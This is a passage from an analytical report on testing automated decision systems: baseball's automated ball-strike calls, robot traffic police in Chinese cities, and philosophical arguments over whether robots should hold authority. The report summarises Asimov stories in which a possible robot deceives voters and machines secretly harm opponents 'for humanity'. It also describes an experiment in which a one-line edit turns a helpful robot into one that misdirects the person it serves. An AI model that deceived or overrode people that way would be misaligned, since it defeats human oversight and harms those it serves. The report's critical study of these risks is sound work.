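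The success rate also depends on how willing players are to take a risk. Baseball Savant's *ABS Metrics Documentation*, from MLB's statistics site, explains how confident a player should be before challenging. Suppose that a successful challenge gains *v* runs on average and a failed one costs 0.2 runs, because the team may need that challenge later. If *p* is the chance of success, a challenge is worthwhile when

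*p* × *v* > (1 − *p*) × 0.2, which means *p* > 0.2/(0.2 + *v*).

The player needs to be only 40% sure if *v* is 0.3 runs, but 80% sure if it is 0.05. A team can therefore lose more than half of its challenges on important pitches and still be using them well. When the batter has three balls and two strikes, the next ball or strike call ends his turn. Players won only 38% of their challenges in that situation up to mid-June, according to Baseball Reference's *2026 MLB Automated Ball-Strike (ABS) Challenge Analysis* (2026). Players have more reason to take a chance on those pitches, so the low success rate doesn't mean that umpires call them more accurately.

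Overturn rates are also a poor way to rank umpires. Over the season, 66% of challenges to Andy Fletcher's calls succeeded, compared with 42% of challenges to Jansen Visconti's. To compare the two umpires' accuracy, we would need to check all of their calls, including those nobody challenged.

### How players changed their game

Players became more willing to challenge during the season, a change that a few weeks of spring training could not have shown. The average rose from 3.76 challenges a game in March to 4.61 in September, mostly because catchers made more of them. Their extra challenges don't seem to have been careless, since the overall success rate was 53.3% up to mid-June and about 54.3% afterwards.

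The tests also could not show how managers would handle individual players. Andy Pages of the Los Angeles Dodgers lost 14 of his 25 challenges during the regular season. After he lost another in the play-offs, his manager barred him from making any more. Tampa Bay's Yandy Díaz came to bat 686 times without challenging a call. In spring training, the Milwaukee Brewers taped a green card to the dugout railing to tell players when they could challenge, but MLB soon stopped this.

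ABS may also have changed how players pitch and bat. Houston's manager, Joe Espada, said batters had become more selective, which forced pitchers to throw into the zone more often. In the first three weeks, batters swung at 46.2% of pitches, down from more than 47% in recent years. Walks rose to 9.9% of turns at bat, which would have been the highest full-season rate since 1969. This rise was consistent with the minor-league trials, where walks increased whenever a league introduced ABS.

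But three weeks are too few to show a lasting change. Strikeouts also rose in April, yet the rate for the whole season was nearly identical to 2025's, according to KSL's *Could checked-swing reviews curb strikeouts?* (2026). Players argued less with umpires, as AP (2025) had expected when MLB approved the system. Before ABS, MLB linked 61.5% of ejections to disputes about balls and strikes.

### South Korea's fully automated zone

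South Korea's top league, the KBO, began a pilot of automated calls in its second-tier league in 2020, with three cameras at each of two ballparks and an earpiece for the umpire (Aju News' *Automatic judging system introduced for professional baseball games*). In October 2023 the KBO decided to automate every ball-and-strike call in the top league from the following season (The Korea Times (2023)).

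In a KBO game in April 2024, the machine called a strike, but the umpire announced a ball. *Robot ump, human error and a hot mic* (Bulley, 2024) describes how the officials then tried to cover up the mistake. A test of the cameras alone would have marked the call correct, much as a test of Waymo's software alone would have missed the remote worker's mistake about the school bus. The KBO responded by giving all ten clubs an earpiece so that they hear the machine's calls when the umpire does (The Korea Times, 2024). In MLB, the scoreboard similarly shows everyone the result of a challenge.

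Some Korean clubs also complained that the zone differed between stadiums. To check, league officials set up a pitching machine at each of the nine ballparks and fired balls at a foam board marked with the strike zone. They compared the system's calls with where the balls had hit. The league concluded that the differences were smaller than the clubs had claimed (Yoo, 2024, *KBO touts accuracy of automated ball-strike system following tests*). The league was judging its own system, but an independent tester could easily repeat the test.

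*Analyzing the Impact of the Automatic Ball-Strike System in Professional Baseball* (2024) used data from 2,515 games in Korea to compare the machine's strike zone with that of human umpires. The machine was more consistent, but in the first half of 2024 only pitchers adjusted to it, while batters did not. Testing the machine with a foam board can show whether it measures pitches accurately, but cannot predict which players will benefit.

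### Where similar tests could work

MLB's tests predicted the season well partly because the machine's task is measurable and its setting hardly changes. Home plate is 17 inches wide in every ballpark, and the cameras stay in place. MLB also had years of results from real games, and a committee of owners, players and an umpire had agreed on the rules before the season began. Pedestrians never agreed to the rules for robots on city streets, so a city street is closer to open use than a baseball season is.

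Checked swings, in which a batter starts to swing and then stops, are harder to automate. Umpires have to decide whether the batter swung, but the official rules do not define a checked swing. To test appeals in one of the two Triple-A leagues in 2026, MLB had to choose a definition, and it counted a swing once the bat had turned more than 45 degrees. The share of swings that missed the ball then fell from 25.3% to 24.1%. In the other league, umpires used the same definition without appeals, and the share barely changed, from 23.0% to 22.9%. This suggests that the appeals made a difference, but it cannot show that 45 degrees is the right limit. The Dodgers' general manager has suggested that the limit may need a slight change.

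Some public roles resemble calling balls and strikes. A fixed speed camera compares a car's speed with the posted limit, and a roadside weighing station compares a lorry's weight with the legal maximum. Their operators can check the measurements against a trusted instrument before anyone receives a fine. Judging whether a driver was careless is more like judging a checked swing. A camera could measure the car's speed and its distance from other vehicles, but people would still have to agree on what counts as careless.

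## Robot traffic police in Chinese cities

Robots went on traffic duty in the eastern Chinese city of Hangzhou on 1 May 2026. They signal to drivers, warn people who break the rules and send records of some violations to the police. Their job is much broader than that of baseball's cameras, but human officers make the final decisions, whereas the cameras' calls are final. The robots had issued more than 230,000 warnings by September. Neither the police nor the manufacturer appears to have published how many of those warnings were correct, or how many people obeyed them.

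### On duty at a junction

Hangzhou has 15 of these robots, all T2 models made by a local company, SUPCON Information. The T2 is 1.88 metres tall, weighs 98 kilograms and monitors the road with cameras and radar, according to a Reuters report carried in AsiaOne's *China puts robocops on traffic duty, minus the arrest powers* (2026). It moves on four wheels and wears a police cap and a reflective vest.

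Each arm has seven joints and can make eight gestures from the Ministry of Public Security's standard set, including "go straight", "stop" and "turn left". The robot is linked to the traffic lights so that its gestures match the signals. It therefore gives drivers no information beyond what the lights give, and when cars stop, nobody can tell whether they stopped for the robot or for the red light. Drivers most need a human officer when the lights fail, and the robot's performance when the lights are working doesn't show what it would do then.

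The robot also looks for e-bike riders without helmets, e-bikes carrying passengers, vehicles past the stop line and pedestrians crossing on red. *Meet China's first robot traffic police squad* (2026), a People's Daily article, describes it telling a rider, "The gentleman in black, your vehicle has gone past the stop line." The rider moved back at once.

The robots' duties vary by location. *Robot traffic police deployed in Hangzhou* (2026) reports that robots near West Lake and the zoo mostly guide pedestrians and give directions, while those at main junctions focus on e-bikes and bicycles. The robots finish work at about 6 p.m. and spend part of the day charging, although World Internet Conference (2026) describes round-the-clock monitoring.

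### Who may punish

If someone ignores three reminders, the system saves a record and sends it to a warning centre at the traffic police. Popa (2026) explains in *China's robot traffic police can do almost everything except stop you* that a human there decides what happens next. The robot cannot fine, stop or arrest anyone. Popa adds that Chinese policing law gives coercive powers to officers, not equipment.

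The robot in a Shanghai street-management pilot has even less to do. A drone looks for shops that break street-trading rules and alerts patrol officers and Lingxi X2, a humanoid robot from AgiBot, the company behind the convenience-store trial. According to the Global Times, the officers assess the case and enforce the law, while the robot explains the rules and answers the shopkeeper's questions. A shopkeeper could still act on a wrong explanation, and AgiBot gave no error rate for the robot's answers.

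Bantian, a part of Shenzhen, uses robots to direct traffic and to patrol. Since 6 March, a robot has stood on a platform in the middle of a junction, where it signals to drivers, blows a whistle and warns offenders (Xinhua, *Robotic traffic police commander debuts in south China's Shenzhen*, 2026). According to Shenzhen Government Online, it works with no traffic officer on site. In July, Bantian's police opened a robot station with humanoid, wheeled and four-legged machines. These patrol the streets, flag unusual behaviour and help to find missing people, while commanders watch the video and give the orders (解 and 全, *坂田机器人警务站正式投用 智能警务装备列装，与真人警力高效协同*, 2026). The published list of duties does not include any power to punish or detain.

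Officials want some robots to do more than give warnings. Shanghai's traffic police tested two other humanoids in July and plan to have them assist with enforcement on the spot, according to 上海发布's *新型交管机器人亮相申城，试点赋能道路交通管理* (2026). Bantian's government has suggested using its traffic robot at alcohol checkpoints and to collect evidence. Elsewhere in Shenzhen, driverless patrol cars and robot dogs already record violations automatically, according to 覃's *从单一装备到“成建制战队”，深圳交警正式启用“机警战队”* (2026). A mistaken warning delays a cyclist by a few seconds, but mistaken evidence could lead to a fine, so an error rate that is acceptable for warnings may be too high for evidence.

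### Tests before and during duty

Hangzhou introduced its robots in stages, as MLB did with its cameras. Development began in June 2025, and the team studied 28 junctions and collected more than 1,200 hours of traffic data. A single robot began trials at several junctions in October and regular duty on 1 December, according to *Hangzhou debuts first AI traffic officer* (2025). Robots helped at a half-marathon in March, and the squad of 15 started work in May. Unlike MLB, which published success rates from its trials, Hangzhou does not appear to have published any for these stages.

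Even after all this preparation, the robots and the tourists asking for directions sometimes failed to understand each other at noisy junctions. Noise had also hampered the robot in the Union College hallway. Each traffic robot also faced a more or less fixed direction and missed what happened on the other sides of the junction. An upgrade in September added a directional microphone, on-screen maps and the ability to turn and watch other directions (骆 and 李, 2026, *劝导交通违法23万余次 日均在岗9小时以上 杭州这位“交警”又有新技能了*).

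According to the police, every improvement came from feedback on the street (王 and 李, 2026, *“杭警智行”交管机器人升级版上岗*). That is a sensible way to develop a robot, but it complicates evaluation because results from the summer may not apply to the robots on duty since September.

Hangzhou's police also showed the robots on stage at an event in Beijing in July. A presenter pretended to cross on red, and a robot signalled him to stop and asked him not to cross, according to *“杭警智行”交管机器人亮相全国舞台 用科技的力量守护出行平安* (王, 郑 and 李, 2026). One person crossing an empty stage is much easier to detect than one among dozens of cyclists in the rain. SUPCON says it has tested the robots for thousands of hours, including at rush hour and in poor weather, but acknowledges that strong sunlight, rain and extreme temperatures can still affect the sensors.

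### What the published figures leave out

| Measure | Published figure | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Detection accuracy | Over 95% (SUPCON) | Definition, sample, results by weather |
| Monthly cases of helmetless riding and stop-line violations | Down by more than 40% overall (SUPCON) | Starting figure, junctions without robots |
| Police workload at key junctions in peak hours | Eased by 30–50% (local press) | How anyone measured it |
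| Compliance with warnings | None | Everything |
| False reports to the police | None | Everything |
| Injuries and complaints | None | Everything |

Reuters could not verify SUPCON's figures, and Hangzhou's traffic police did not respond to its request for comment.

The accuracy figure could mean at least two things. It could mean that 95% of warnings were correct, in which case about 11,500 of the 230,000 were mistaken. It could also mean that the robot classifies 95% of all riders correctly. Suppose that 50 of every 1,000 riders have no helmet. The robot would correctly warn roughly 48 of them, but it would also warn roughly 48 of the 950 riders wearing helmets, so half of its warnings would be wrong. If helmetless riding then fell by 40%, to 30 riders in 1,000, the share of wrong warnings would rise to 63%, even though the robot's accuracy had not changed.

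The three-reminder rule should filter out some errors before they reach the police. If each reading had an independent 5% chance of being wrong, three readings in a row would all be wrong once in 8,000 cases. But a robot that mistakes an unusual helmet for a hat will probably do so all three times. The human who checks the record may catch that error, but won't see violations the robot missed.

The number of warnings is a poor measure of whether people obey. The robots issued 11,897 warnings in their first three days, almost 4,000 a day and one every 1 minute 43 seconds of duty, according to eWeek's *China Deploys ‘Robot Police’ to Manage Holiday Traffic Surge*. The police total in 盛 and 李 (2026), *更全面了！杭州“钢铁交警”升级，开展交通违法劝导23万余次*, averages fewer than 2,000 a day over the first four months. The rate may have fallen because people started to follow the rules, but the holiday crowds had also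 gone home, and some robots may have been out of service.

Some of the totals are also hard to date. The People's Daily article, which Hangzhou's government website carried in late June, reports 647.7 hours of service since May. Fifteen robots working eight or nine hours a day would reach that total in about five days, so the figure probably dates from early May.

Police officer Chen Sanchuan said people accept the robots' reminders more willingly because they are objective and direct. He may be right, but he gave no data. Compliance is also hard to define for some violations. A rider past the stop line can move back, but a rider without a helmet can't get one at the junction and will leave when the light turns green, whether or not the warning had any effect.

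The robots may cause some of the disorder they are supposed to prevent. In the first days, crowds stood in the street and on crossings to film them, according to Newswav's *China deploys country’s first robot police squad*. Passers-by were still stopping for photographs in September. Around West Lake the novelty may never wear off, because new tourists keep arriving, whereas commuters at the main junctions see the same robot every morning. Comparing compliance at the two kinds of site over several months would show whether people obey the robots less once they are used to them.

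No serious injury appears in the published accounts, but they are not a systematic count. If all 15 robots worked nine hours a day until mid-September, they worked about 18,500 hours in total. By the rule of three, even a confirmed count of zero would rule out only rates above about one serious injury per 6,200 hours. A fleet of 200 robots on the same schedule would work 6,200 hours in three or four days.

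Privacy complaints would need a separate count. In April, before the Hangzhou squad started work, OECD's *AI-Powered Robot Police Deployed in Chinese Cities Raise Privacy Concerns* (2026) recorded that people online worried police robots could leak personal information, but it listed no actual harm.

### Fifty robots in August, 200 by the end of the year

In August 2026, SUPCON said that nearly 50 of its robots were working in about eight cities in three provinces. It expected to have almost 200 working by the end of the year, which would require adding about eight a week. The company does not appear to have published a newer count by mid-November.

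Traffic robots have spread, but several companies make them. *交警机器人在20多个城市上岗，现场看它如何指挥交通* (赵 and 何, 2026) reports that they were in use in more than 20 cities in August, a count that probably includes other makers' machines. *Humanoid robot traffic police on duty at 2026 Hangzhou Marathon* (Global Times, 2026) reports that a humanoid from DEEP Robotics worked at the marathon on 1 November.

On 18 November, another maker, 星辰通用, began a trial on a public road in Changsha (郭, 2026, *智能“新警员”上岗*). Its robot had previously worked in visitor services at APEC events in Shenzhen, which was little preparation for directing traffic at a junction. The Changsha robot calls in human officers to handle accidents and arguments (HuffPost Greece, *Ρομπότ τροχονόμος στη Κίνα*).

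On 1 October, the Hangzhou police opened a roadside booth where a robot can park and recharge by itself. According to 钱 (2026), in *全国首个人机协同智慧岗亭亮相杭州街头*, the aim is to let a robot look after an area instead of a single spot.

The strongest argument for adding more robots is that they may save officers time. The robots have stood at busy junctions for months, repeating reminders that officers would otherwise have to give. If they really cut the peak workload by 30 to 50%, a city might want more of them even if violations stayed the same. But nobody has published officers' hours before and after the robots arrived, or what a robot costs to buy and maintain. Pan Weijia, a Pudong official, said his bureau would concentrate on evaluating performance in the Shanghai pilot rather than on adding robots. It is better to evaluate first, because officials will find it harder to admit that the robots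 don't work once their city has 200 of them.

### A trial that could settle it

Hangzhou could run a proper evaluation with the equipment it already has. The police can dispatch the mobile robots from a central platform, so each week they could choose at random which junctions get one. Fixed cameras would count violations per 1,000 riders at every junction, with or without a robot.

Comparing junctions with and without robots matters because violations can fall for other reasons. In a hypothetical example, helmetless riding falls from 100 to 58 per 1,000 riders at junctions with robots. Over the same months, it falls from 100 to 75 at similar junctions without them, perhaps because of a publicity campaign. The robots' effect is then 42 − 25, or 17 fewer helmetless riders per 1,000.

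Some junctions should get only a camera and a loudspeaker on a pole, giving the same warnings as the robots. If riders responded just as well to those, the city would be paying for robot arms and uniforms that had no effect on riders' behaviour.

To measure accuracy, reviewers would watch a random sample of all riders, without knowing which ones the robot had flagged. They would need separate results for rain, glare and dusk, and a separate check of the records sent to the police. If they examined 300 of those records and found no mistakes, the false-report rate would probably be below 1%. The police would also have to log every collision, complaint and emergency stop.

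Before starting, the city should decide what result would make it withdraw the robots. No Chinese city appears to have announced one.

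## Arguments for and against robots in roles of authority

A careful trial in Hangzhou could show that traffic robots reduce violations and rarely accuse the wrong rider. Someone might conclude that the city should then let them issue fines, or even put them in charge. That conclusion relies on an argument with four steps:

1. In tests, robots judge more consistently than people do.
2. Those tests predict how the robots would behave in office.
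3. Better conduct in office justifies having the authority.
4. Robots should therefore replace people in roles of authority.

### A robot runs for mayor

Isaac Asimov made an early case for robot rulers in his 1946 short story "Evidence". Stephen Byerley, a district attorney, is running for mayor when a political opponent accuses him of being a robot. Robots in Asimov's fiction must obey three built-in laws, the first of which forbids harming people. Susan Calvin, a robot psychologist, would welcome a robot in office. In a passage quoted in LitCharts' *Stephen Byerley Character Analysis*, she says the laws would make it incapable "of tyranny, of corruption, of stupidity, of prejudice".

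Calvin trusts the built-in laws rather than a record of tests, and the story shows how hard it would be to test for them. Breaking a law would prove Byerley human, but if he keeps them all, he may be a robot or just a very good man. At a rally, a heckler dares Byerley to hit him. Byerley does, Calvin declares him human, and he wins the election. He later admits that his own campaign spread the rumour that he couldn't hit anyone, so that somebody would dare him to. Calvin then points out that a robot could have thrown the punch if the heckler was also a robot, in which case Byerley may have supplied the heckler too.

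Calvin says Byerley was a very good mayor. But if he was a robot, people had voted for him under a false belief. Anyone who judges rulers only by their conduct has no reason to object. In a sequel, "The Evitable Conflict" (1950), machines run the world economy well but don't explain some apparent errors. Calvin concludes that they are deliberately harming a few opponents for the good of humanity. Byerley finds this horrible, but Calvin suggests it may be wonderful.

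### Consistency and its costs

Human judgement varies for reasons unrelated to the case. An officer who would fine a driver in the morning may be tired by evening and let the same driver go. A program with fixed rules gives the same answer to the same input at any hour, and it doesn't take bribes or favour relatives. In Korean baseball, the automated strike zone was more consistent than the umpires. Critics of machine authority value consistency too. In *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation* (2022), the philosopher Seth Lazar counts treating like cases alike among the requirements of legitimate power.

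Robots can also spare officers the danger of standing in traffic. They don't need the power to punish to do this, since a robot can watch the junction while a human elsewhere decides on fines, as in Hangzhou. But some of the danger officers face comes from enforcement itself, such as walking up to a stopped car at night, and a robot without enforcement powers would leave that job to them.

A consistent judge can still be wrong every time. Statisticians divide error into two parts:

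average squared error = (average error)² + variance.

In an invented example, the correct fine for an offence is €100. Human officers set fines that average €100 with a standard deviation of €20, so their average squared error is 0² + 20² = 400. A program always sets €110, so its average squared error is 10² + 0 = 100. The program is more accurate for the typical driver. But over 10,000 fines, the officers' errors mostly cancel out and the total is within about €4,000 of the correct amount, while the program overcharges drivers by €100,000 in total.

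A defender of the program could reply that one correction fixes every copy, as with Waymo's taxis, while no single correction would work for 500 officers. But someone has to notice the error first. When two officers disagree, at least one of them is wrong, but copies of the program always agree, so comparing them can't reveal an error.

Lazar gives the example of Australia's "Robodebt" system, which averaged people's income to calculate whether they had received too much in benefits, and automatically sent out thousands of debt notices. If a woman earned $26,000 in six months, then lost her job and claimed benefits for the next six, averaging would make it appear that she had earned $1,000 every fortnight, even while she had no income. This method would make the same mistake for everyone with similarly uneven earnings, so it would pass a test of consistency. According to Lazar, the errors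 fell disproportionately on those who could least afford them.

A single choice by a supplier can spread just as widely. US courts use the COMPAS program to help decide whom to detain before trial. In *Automatic Authorities*, Lazar (2024) points out that the developer's choice between definitions of fairness affects thousands of cases. Previously, nobody could influence bail decisions in so many places without going through legislatures or higher courts.

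Programs can also learn bias from past decisions. Suppose 50 of every 1,000 riders in each of two districts ride without a helmet. Officers check 80% of riders in one district and 40% in the other, so they record 40 offences per 1,000 riders in the first and 20 in the second. A program that learns from these records will rate riders in the first district as twice as likely to offend. If the police then send more robots there, the new records will seem to confirm that rating.

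Testers can look for bias in a program by changing one detail of a case, such as the person's race, and checking whether the decision changes. They can repeat this thousands of times, which nobody can do with a judge. However, Lazar warns that programs are good at inferring race from other details, so changing that one entry may not reveal the bias.

For some decisions, testers cannot count all the errors. Suppose a program recommends releasing 800 of 1,000 defendants and detaining 200, and the court agrees. If police rearrest 80 of the 800, the program was wrong about those 80. But nobody can observe what the other 200 would have done if released, so the program's error rate could be anywhere from 8% to 28%. Human judges' decisions have the same problem, so a test cannot easily show whether the program or the judges decide better.

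The comparison also depends on whether the robot is measured against one person or a group. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026) cites the political theorist Hélène Landemore, who argues that groups of people who think differently can outperform individual experts. If a robot is right 85% of the time and a magistrate 80%, the robot is more accurate than that magistrate. But three such magistrates who err independently and decide by majority are right 89.6% of the time (0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2), while three copies of the robot, which make the same errors, are still right only 85% of the time.

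### Changing a robot's values after the test

Even if a robot does better than a panel of magistrates in a test, the result applies only while the robot keeps the values it had then. Vanderelst and Winfield (2018), in *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots*, demonstrated how easily those values can change. They used two 60-centimetre humanoid robots. One stood in for a person choosing between two buttons, only one of which earned a reward. The other, an assistant, had information on which button was correct. It predicted the results of several possible actions, rated them and chose the best. It pointed to the correct button when the "person" headed for the wrong one, and otherwise stayed where it was.

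The researchers then changed how the assistant rated outcomes by editing one line of its program. After one such edit, the assistant went for the reward itself. After another, it directed the "person" to the wrong button. It needed no new abilities for this, because a robot that can predict what will help someone can also predict what will harm them.

Vanderelst and Winfield call this result "hardly surprising". Their experiment used a 3 by 2.5 metre arena and no human participants, and the assistant's program assumed that the "person" would always follow its directions. The experiment shows that a robot can keep all its tested skills and use them for a different purpose, but not how often anyone would tamper with a real robot.

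The change could also be hard to notice, because the helpful assistant and the harmful one both sometimes pointed and sometimes stood still. Only an observer who knew which button was correct could tell them apart. The volunteers who followed a robot through a smoky hallway did not know which exit to take.

Vanderelst and Winfield describe three ways a robot's values could go wrong. A manufacturer might secretly design the robot to exploit its users, a user or engineer might choose bad settings, or a hacker might change the rules of a whole fleet. They suggest fixing the settings, encrypting the rules or having the robot verify them with a secure server, but doubt that these measures would stop a determined attacker. They conclude with serious doubts about building ethical decision-making into robots whose failures could hurt people. In Robohub's *Why ethical robots might not be such a good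 idea after all* (2018), Winfield explains that he had previously thought the benefits outweighed the risks.

Designers may be able to leave explicit ethical rules out of a driverless car, but this is harder with a robot in authority. A robot that decides who deserves a fine needs some standard of what people deserve, and someone could change that standard.

Supporters of robots can reply that people are corruptible too, and that a program is easier to check. Inspectors can detect any change by comparing the code in each robot with the code that passed the test, but they can't check in this way whether a magistrate's values have changed since her appointment. This is a good answer to secret tampering, provided the inspectors are independent of anyone who might tamper. The comparison doesn't help when the operator openly installs a faulty update, as Waymo did before its taxis began passing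 school buses.

If robots replaced human officers, people would still be tempted to bribe someone. A single bribe to a person who can change the robots' software might corrupt 200 robots, whereas it might take 200 bribes to corrupt that many officers.

### When good judgement justifies authority

Even if the tests are sound and nobody tampers with the robot, it might not have any right to give orders. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Authority* (2004) distinguishes theoretical authority, which gives people reasons to believe something, as a doctor's diagnosis does, from practical authority, which gives them reasons to act. A good test record could give a robot theoretical authority, but a traffic officer needs practical authority.

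*The Service Conception* explains the normal justification thesis, the central idea of the legal philosopher Joseph Raz's "service conception" of authority. Under this thesis, an authority is justified when a person would act better on the reasons that already apply to her by following its commands than by not following them. A driver, for example, already has reason to avoid a collision and to let others pass. If she does both better by following a robot's signals, that counts in favour of the robot's authority. On this view, test results are directly relevant to whether that authority is justified.

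Raz adds two other conditions. The commands should reflect the reasons that apply to their recipients, and acting correctly must be more important in the matter than deciding for oneself. Even a robot that chose people's spouses better than they could would have no authority to assign them.

Raz also holds that a legitimate command replaces a person's own weighing of the reasons, rather than adding one more consideration to it. A calculation shows why this can make sense. Suppose a driver at a blind junction must either go or wait. The robot is right 95% of the time and the driver 80%, and their mistakes are independent. They disagree in

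0.95 × 0.20 + 0.05 × 0.80 = 23% of cases.

Out of every 100 decisions, the driver and the robot disagree on 23. The robot is right in 19 of those and the driver in four. A driver who always obeys is right 95% of the time. A driver who follows her own judgement in a random half of the disagreements is right only 87.5% of the time, so she loses half the benefit of having the robot.

The result is different if the driver can tell when the robot is wrong. If she sees a child that the robot has missed, she should stop, even if the robot signals her to go. Authority in Raz's sense can be limited in scope, so a robot might have authority over who goes first but not over whether to drive into someone.

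Raz's condition also applies to each person separately, and a test average may hide exceptions. A driver who is right 97% of the time would do worse by following a robot that is right 95% of the time. At a junction, though, even an excellent driver usually does better by obeying the robot, because traffic flows safely only if everyone follows the same signals. This argument for obedience is weaker for a robot magistrate, because sentencing one person doesn't require others to coordinate with that person.

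According to *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, Raz restricts his thesis to situations where people can still judge the authority's performance for themselves. The paper is about AI far more capable than people, but the restriction also matters for ordinary robots. If the police publish no error rates, riders have little basis for deciding whether a robot's judgement is better than their own.

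### Why being right may not be enough

Raz, in *The Problem of Authority*, concedes that his account "may well appear to be too thin". Scott Hershovitz argues in *Legitimacy Democracy and Razian Authority* that Raz's normal justification thesis does not explain what makes a democratic authority legitimate. The philosopher David Estlund describes the assumption that someone who knows better is entitled to rule as the "expert/boss fallacy".

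*Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation* (2024) asks why Magistrate Smith may decide someone's bail conditions but Joe, who is not a magistrate, may not, even though Joe might make better decisions. *The Death of the Legal Author* (2026) notes that authority in law always depends on a legal rule that grants it. A robot therefore cannot gain legal authority by scoring well on tests, but a legislature could pass a rule granting it.

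Some philosophers think authority requires consent. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, A. John Simmons and Leslie Green hold that everyone has a right not to have duties imposed by others, which only consent can waive. John Locke thought people could consent tacitly, for instance by staying in a country. David Hume replied that this is like saying a man carried onto a ship against his will accepts the captain's authority because he doesn't jump into the sea. Similarly, a cyclist who must pass through a junction controlled by a robot to get to work has not obviously consented to the robot's orders.

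But the same cyclist probably never consented to the human officer's authority either. If legitimate authority requires individual consent, hardly any state has it, a conclusion Simmons accepts. The objection therefore gives no reason to prefer human police to robot police.

Lazar's argument relies on democratic authorisation instead of each person's consent. He asks whether power serves good ends, whether its holders exercise it in the right way, and whether they are the right people to hold it. Tests of a robot's decisions mainly concern the ends. Exercising power in the right way requires keeping within limits and following rules that people know in advance. People must also be able to see the evidence against them, contest decisions and remove those in power. Lazar thinks we would have reason to overthrow even a wise and kind dictator.

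In one of Lazar's examples, a town uses a computer to choose 100 litter constables at random, tells only the people chosen and keeps no record. The next day, none of them can prove their right to issue penalties. Lazar concludes that the town has failed to give them authority. A robot in a police cap would have the same problem if nobody could find out who had authorised it and what it was allowed to do.

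Lazar therefore wants explanations that let a reasonably competent citizen work out whether those in power are using their power legitimately. In *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, Abiri (2026) goes further in one respect, arguing that an opaque system lacks legitimacy no matter how accurate its measured performance is.

Supporters of opaque but accurate machines often point to medicine, where most patients would choose a drug that works better over one that doctors can explain better. Lazar replies that medicine has three advantages: researchers can check a treatment in trials, patients have reason to trust their doctors, and both want the patient to recover. A police force may have none of these. If the force can show that its robot is accurate, and an independent body supervises it, the comparison with medicine becomes more convincing.

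Supporters can also object that people cannot really explain their own decisions. Lazar answers that institutions can state the rule, the evidence and the official's authority to decide without access to the official's private thoughts, and a machine's operator could do the same. He doesn't demand a technical account of how the program works.

Traffic lights show that a machine can meet most of these requirements. They direct millions of people, but public authorities install them under known laws, the rule is simple, and witnesses can say whether the light was red. These requirements may be harder to meet with more complex machines. In *Lecture I* (2024), Lazar doubts that the most powerful AI systems could satisfy even a basic requirement of publicity, because they are so hard to understand. A city might therefore reasonably choose a slightly less accurate robot whose rules its residents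 can understand.

### Who answers for a mistake

Explanations also matter when someone has to take responsibility. Suppose a robot's mistake puts an innocent person in a cell overnight. The robot's program had learned from data, so its engineers did not foresee the mistake. The operator followed the instructions, and no officer had time to intervene. Punishing the robot would achieve nothing. Philosophers call this a responsibility gap, in which someone has been wronged but nobody seems to deserve the blame.

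The idea that robots exercise power themselves is least convincing for robots that follow fixed rules. Lazar says such a system may be a tool of the people who put it in place. He thinks a system may exercise power itself if it learns its own behaviour and works at a speed and scale that its operators cannot effectively control. The operators are also hardest to blame in those cases.

Vanderelst and Winfield insist that a robot cannot be responsible and that humans always must be. Records can help identify those humans. When a Waymo taxi passed a stopped school bus in January 2026, investigators could trace the decision to a remote worker's wrong answer. But the record did not show how to divide the blame between the worker and the company that designed the job.

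A law could close the gap by naming an official who must answer for every decision a robot makes. That would give a wronged person someone to complain to and perhaps a right to compensation. It could also make the official a scapegoat. An officer who approves 400 robot reports in an eight-hour shift has 72 seconds for each, which may be too little time to spot a convincing mistake.

Human institutions also have responsibility gaps. Officers forget what happened, protect one another or blame a committee. A robot that records what it detected, which rule it applied and who approved the result could provide a clearer account than an officer's memory, but whether that helps depends on who is allowed to see the record.

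### Advice, appeals and final decisions

The strength of these objections depends on how much power the robot has. It may advise a person who decides, make a decision that someone can appeal, or make a final decision.

| Objection | Robot advises | Robot decides, with appeal | Robot decides finally |
|---|---|---|---|
| One error affects many people | If officials rarely question the advice | Everyone who does not appeal | Everyone affected |
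| Someone changes its values | Officials may notice bad advice | Appeals may reveal a pattern | Only outside checks can reveal it |
| Nobody authorised it | Mainly a question about the official | Applies | Applies |
| It gives no explanation | The official cannot weigh the advice | People cannot prepare an appeal | People cannot tell whether it followed the rules |
| Nobody answers for mistakes | The official does | The appeal body does, for cases it hears | A gap, unless the law names someone |

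A robot that only gives advice is in effect making the decisions if an official accepts every recommendation, so leaving authority with a human avoids less of the trouble than it seems to. The experiments on obedience show that people sometimes follow a robot even after seeing it make a mistake. A city that describes its robot as an adviser should therefore count how often officials overrule it and how often they are right to do so.

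A right to appeal protects people only if they use it. Suppose a robot issues 10,000 fines and 500 are wrong. If a fifth of the people wrongly fined appeal and 90% of them win, the appeals correct 90 mistakes and leave 410. People with little money or time may be less likely to appeal, and people have no reason to appeal against a mistake in their own favour. The appeal must also go to someone who can judge the case differently, because the same program would give the same answer to the same evidence.

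Letting a machine make final decisions is hardest to justify, but it isn't always wrong. Every system of appeals has to end somewhere, and human supreme courts make mistakes too. In baseball, cameras settle disputed pitches under rules approved by a committee that included players. Testers can check the cameras' measurements, and nobody loses their liberty over a mistake. A robot that made final decisions about bail would lack most of those safeguards, and nobody could check whether it had been right about the people it detained.

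Governments may give robots more power for reasons other than the quality of their judgement. *Public Constitutional AI* (2024) predicts that lower costs and greater efficiency will drive the spread of automated decisions, and calls this shift inevitable but potentially desirable. Even if that prediction is correct, governments can choose which decisions to automate and who hears appeals.

Even if a robot judges better than people, that doesn't show it should replace them, because the two might do better together. Suppose a robot errs in 5% of cases, and a human reviewer catches half of those errors but wrongly overturns 1% of the robot's correct decisions. The combined error rate is 2.5% + 0.95%, or about 3.5%, which is better than the robot alone. If the reviewer wrongly overturns 3% of the correct decisions instead, the combined rate is about 5.4%, and human review makes the results worse.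 A city could measure how often the reviewer catches errors and how often the reviewer overturns correct decisions while the robot is only advising, if the city can establish the right answer for a sample of cases.

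## Methods for checking robots after release

While a robot only gives advice, a city can count its mistakes before they affect anyone. The maker of a delivery robot can start similarly, by having the software make decisions that nobody carries out, and then give it more autonomy as the evidence grows. Suppose a company wants to run 100 of these robots on a city's pavements, and the robot has just passed its last controlled test.

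A company can't prove before release that its robot is safe enough. *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) describes this problem as circular, because only large-scale use can settle how safe a self-driving car is, but the uncertainty is a reason not to start. It proposes basing the decision to deploy on a combination of validation, rigorous engineering, feedback after release and a sound safety culture. Collecting feedback exposes the public to the robot, so the company has to limit how many people it puts at risk at once.

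### What the last controlled test covers

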